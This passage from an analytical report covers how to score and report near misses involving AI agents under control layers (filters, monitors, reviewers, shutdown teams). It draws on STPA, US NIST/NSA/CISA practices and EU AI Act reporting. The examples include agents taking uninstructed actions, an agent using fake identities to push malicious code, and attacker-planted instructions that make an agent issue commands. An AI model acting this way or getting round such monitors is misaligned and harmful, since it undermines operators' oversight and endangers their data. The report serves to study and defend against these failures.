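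This reasoning fails when the events depend on different unknowns. Suppose another company, with its own reviewers, reports a near miss with a score between 0.1 and 0.2. That range falls within the first company's 0.02 to 0.36, so the ranges don't determine which near miss ranks higher. The range for the malicious code in the UK institute's tests, 0.00001 to 0.95, covers nearly every score another event could have. Ranking events by their highest possible scores would put this one near the top only because nobody has measured how often maintainers approve such code.

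If a company knows only the separate miss rates of its layers, the score after a filter miss can be anything from 0 to 1. Publishing that range is honest but doesn't help anyone set priorities. The company would do better to report how many layers were left and say which test would narrow the range.

### When harm occurs although every layer works

Counting, weighing and multiplying all treat an accident as a series of barrier failures. Systems-theoretic hazard analysis instead attributes accidents to unsafe interactions between parts that may each work as intended.

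In a hypothetical case, a reviewer approves a command to copy customer records to the company's own test server. While the command waits in a queue, another team follows its normal procedure and reassigns the server's address to an outside contractor. The command then tries to send the records to the contractor, but no data leaves the company because the contractor's server is offline. The reviewer made the right decision with the facts available, and the filter and monitor correctly recognised an approved command. Since no layer failed, this event isn't a near miss under the definition used here, although only luck prevented the harm.

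Better reviewers wouldn't have prevented the problem, because the command became harmful only after the review. An analyst could still insist that the review failed because it let the command through.

Interactions between automated systems have caused real harm. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other, and nearly a trillion dollars of market value was lost within minutes. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) mentions this case and another from Germany, where fuel prices rose because pricing algorithms responded to each other without explicit coordination.

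The best-known form of this analysis is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has four stages:

1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For every command, ask whether it could be unsafe if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong situation, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
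4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

An analyst reviewing the third stage might notice that an approval to copy data stays valid while the command waits, even if the destination changes. The company could fix this by making approvals expire or by rechecking the destination just before the copy starts.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to confidential code. Its map of the system includes monitors, a human auditor, the team that can shut the agent down, and the software that passes messages between them. Its examples of unsafe commands include a shutdown that comes too late and a human check that wrongly clears something malicious. An event tree could represent both as failed layers, but it might treat the shutdown as only a success or failure and leave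 out how much its timing matters.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The demonstration makes this plausible but doesn't measure the advantage, which would require two teams to analyse the same system, one with STPA and one without. It also covers only one of 18 hazards and four unsafe commands chosen for illustration. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is a hindsight judgement about the reliability of a service, not about AI agents.

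Supporters of near-miss scoring can reply that STPA helps a company find out how harm could occur, while a score estimates how close one event came to causing it. The company can't use a list of unsafe commands to determine whether Monday's near miss was more serious than Tuesday's. But it also can't use an event tree to score a path that nobody has put in it, and even the NRC's models had such gaps.

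STPA and event trees can be used together. Mylius recommends STPA as a complement to existing methods or a check on what they cover. After an STPA study, the company could add a fork to its event tree for "the destination changed after approval" and estimate how often that occurs. Adding a fork works when an interaction has a clear sequence, but it works poorly for algorithms that keep reacting to each other, because there is no fixed order of layers to draw.

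### What the US practices cover

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The practices refer to "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

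NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control near-miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The agencies define a control incident as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside is affected.

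These categories don't match the ones used for scoring:

| Event | Category for scoring | Likely US category |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is off for ten days and the agent attempts nothing | Degraded condition | Control near-miss, if an incident was reasonably foreseeable |
| The agent's unauthorised command gets past the filter and the monitor stops it | Near miss | Near-miss or incident, depending on whether the action was significant and compromised a control |
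| An agent uses fake identities to promote malicious code and a maintainer refuses it | Near miss, if the end state is the project accepting the code | Control incident |
| An attacker's hidden instructions make the agent issue a command, and the monitor stops it | Near miss, if the filter missed it | Neither, because the agencies treat the action as instructed |

The last row is a serious gap for scoring. A customer database needs the same protection whether the idea of copying it came from the agent or an attacker. A company that keeps detailed records only of uninstructed actions would lack them for many of the real demands on its filter and monitor. The agencies' distinction is still useful for finding causes, so the company should record who instructed the action and score the event either way.

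The agencies recommend that organisations set up severity scoring for incidents and near misses, but they leave the scores themselves to future work. Until that work is done, two companies can follow the same practice and produce scores that aren't comparable.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the recommendations on evidence. Organisations should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs and preserve any model weights, test environments and rejected actions that an investigation needs. They should check that stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. After meeting their legal reporting duties, they should voluntarily share information on incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA.

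A company that followed these recommendations would have most of the evidence needed to reconstruct one event. It might still lack the number of demands on the layer, because investigating one failure doesn't require counting the times the layer worked.

Some of this may change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information among its areas for future work. MeriTalk reports that NIST is also considering adding a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions to its incident guidance. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Whether the bill would produce near-miss records depends on how the final law defines an incident.

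### What EU law leaves out

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Article 3 defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty doesn't cover a near miss that leads to none of these outcomes, however close it came to causing one.

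European aviation law requires people in the industry to report many events that could have endangered an aircraft, which is why aviation authorities have near misses to grade.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models mentions near misses as supporting data in a report on a serious incident, so a company that has had only near misses would have no report to attach them to.

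Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 because the draft assumes that each incident is a single occurrence caused by a single system. That assumption would also cause problems for scoring. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents shared information, and a form designed for one system would hide the dependence between their attempts. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft gives outsiders no structured way to report. In both the Hugging Face case and the UK institute's case, an outside party stopped the harm and knew things that the agents' operator didn't. The US practices do recommend a channel for reports from outsiders.

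The guidelines were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission could use the delay to add a voluntary near-miss form.

### What a report needs before anyone can score it

Eight fields would let an outside analyst reconstruct an event and choose a method for grading it:

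| Field | What to record | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers called on | Every layer between the attempt and the harm, including any that were switched off or not reached | To draw the event tree or count the layers left |
| Order | Which layer acted first, second and so on | Later layers receive only what earlier ones let through |
| Result | Whether each layer stopped the action, missed it, was unavailable or faced no demand | To decide which failure probabilities become 1 |
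| Time | When the attempt, each response and the discovery took place, and when a broken layer last worked | To calculate exposure time and judge recovery |
| Versions | The model, settings and instructions of the agent and of each layer | To find the test results that apply |
| Shared components | Base models, training data, logs, login servers and suppliers that layers have in common | To estimate how likely layers are to fail together |
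| Number of demands | How many actions each layer received and stopped over a stated period | To estimate failure probabilities and the frequency of events |
| How harm was averted | A layer, an improvised recovery or luck | To decide how much credit to give |

An analyst can count the layers left using the first three fields, the last field and the worst likely outcome. An interval score also requires the versions and shared components, and a trustworthy single number requires all eight fields.

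*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a similar record for countries to share. It would include the agent's assignment and tools, what the agent did beyond that assignment, the evidence, how the event was detected and contained, the effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. It would also separate what the agent did from what researchers think it intended, which would help analysts score observed actions without relying on guesses about intention. But the proposal leaves out the number of demands and the components that layers share, so an analyst could describe the event well and still be unable to estimate a probability.

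ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop recommended common reporting formats and detailed records of models, infrastructure and third-party dependencies. Those records would supply much of the information on versions and shared components. Participants also found that AI incidents are hard to reproduce because a system may give different outputs under similar conditions. A company that replays a near miss should therefore replay it many times and report the settings it used and how often each layer failed.

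Some fields are risky to publish because an attacker could use a list of shared components and recent misses to find commands that defeat several layers at once. The company could give the full record to a regulator and the affected parties, and publish only the number of layers left, the score or range, and the assumption behind it.

The number of demands is probably the field that companies most often lack, but they can collect it without storing every command. Each layer could count the actions it receives and stops each day, separately for each version. These counts can't reveal attacks that every layer missed, so the company would still need to occasionally send test commands through the whole system and count those separately.
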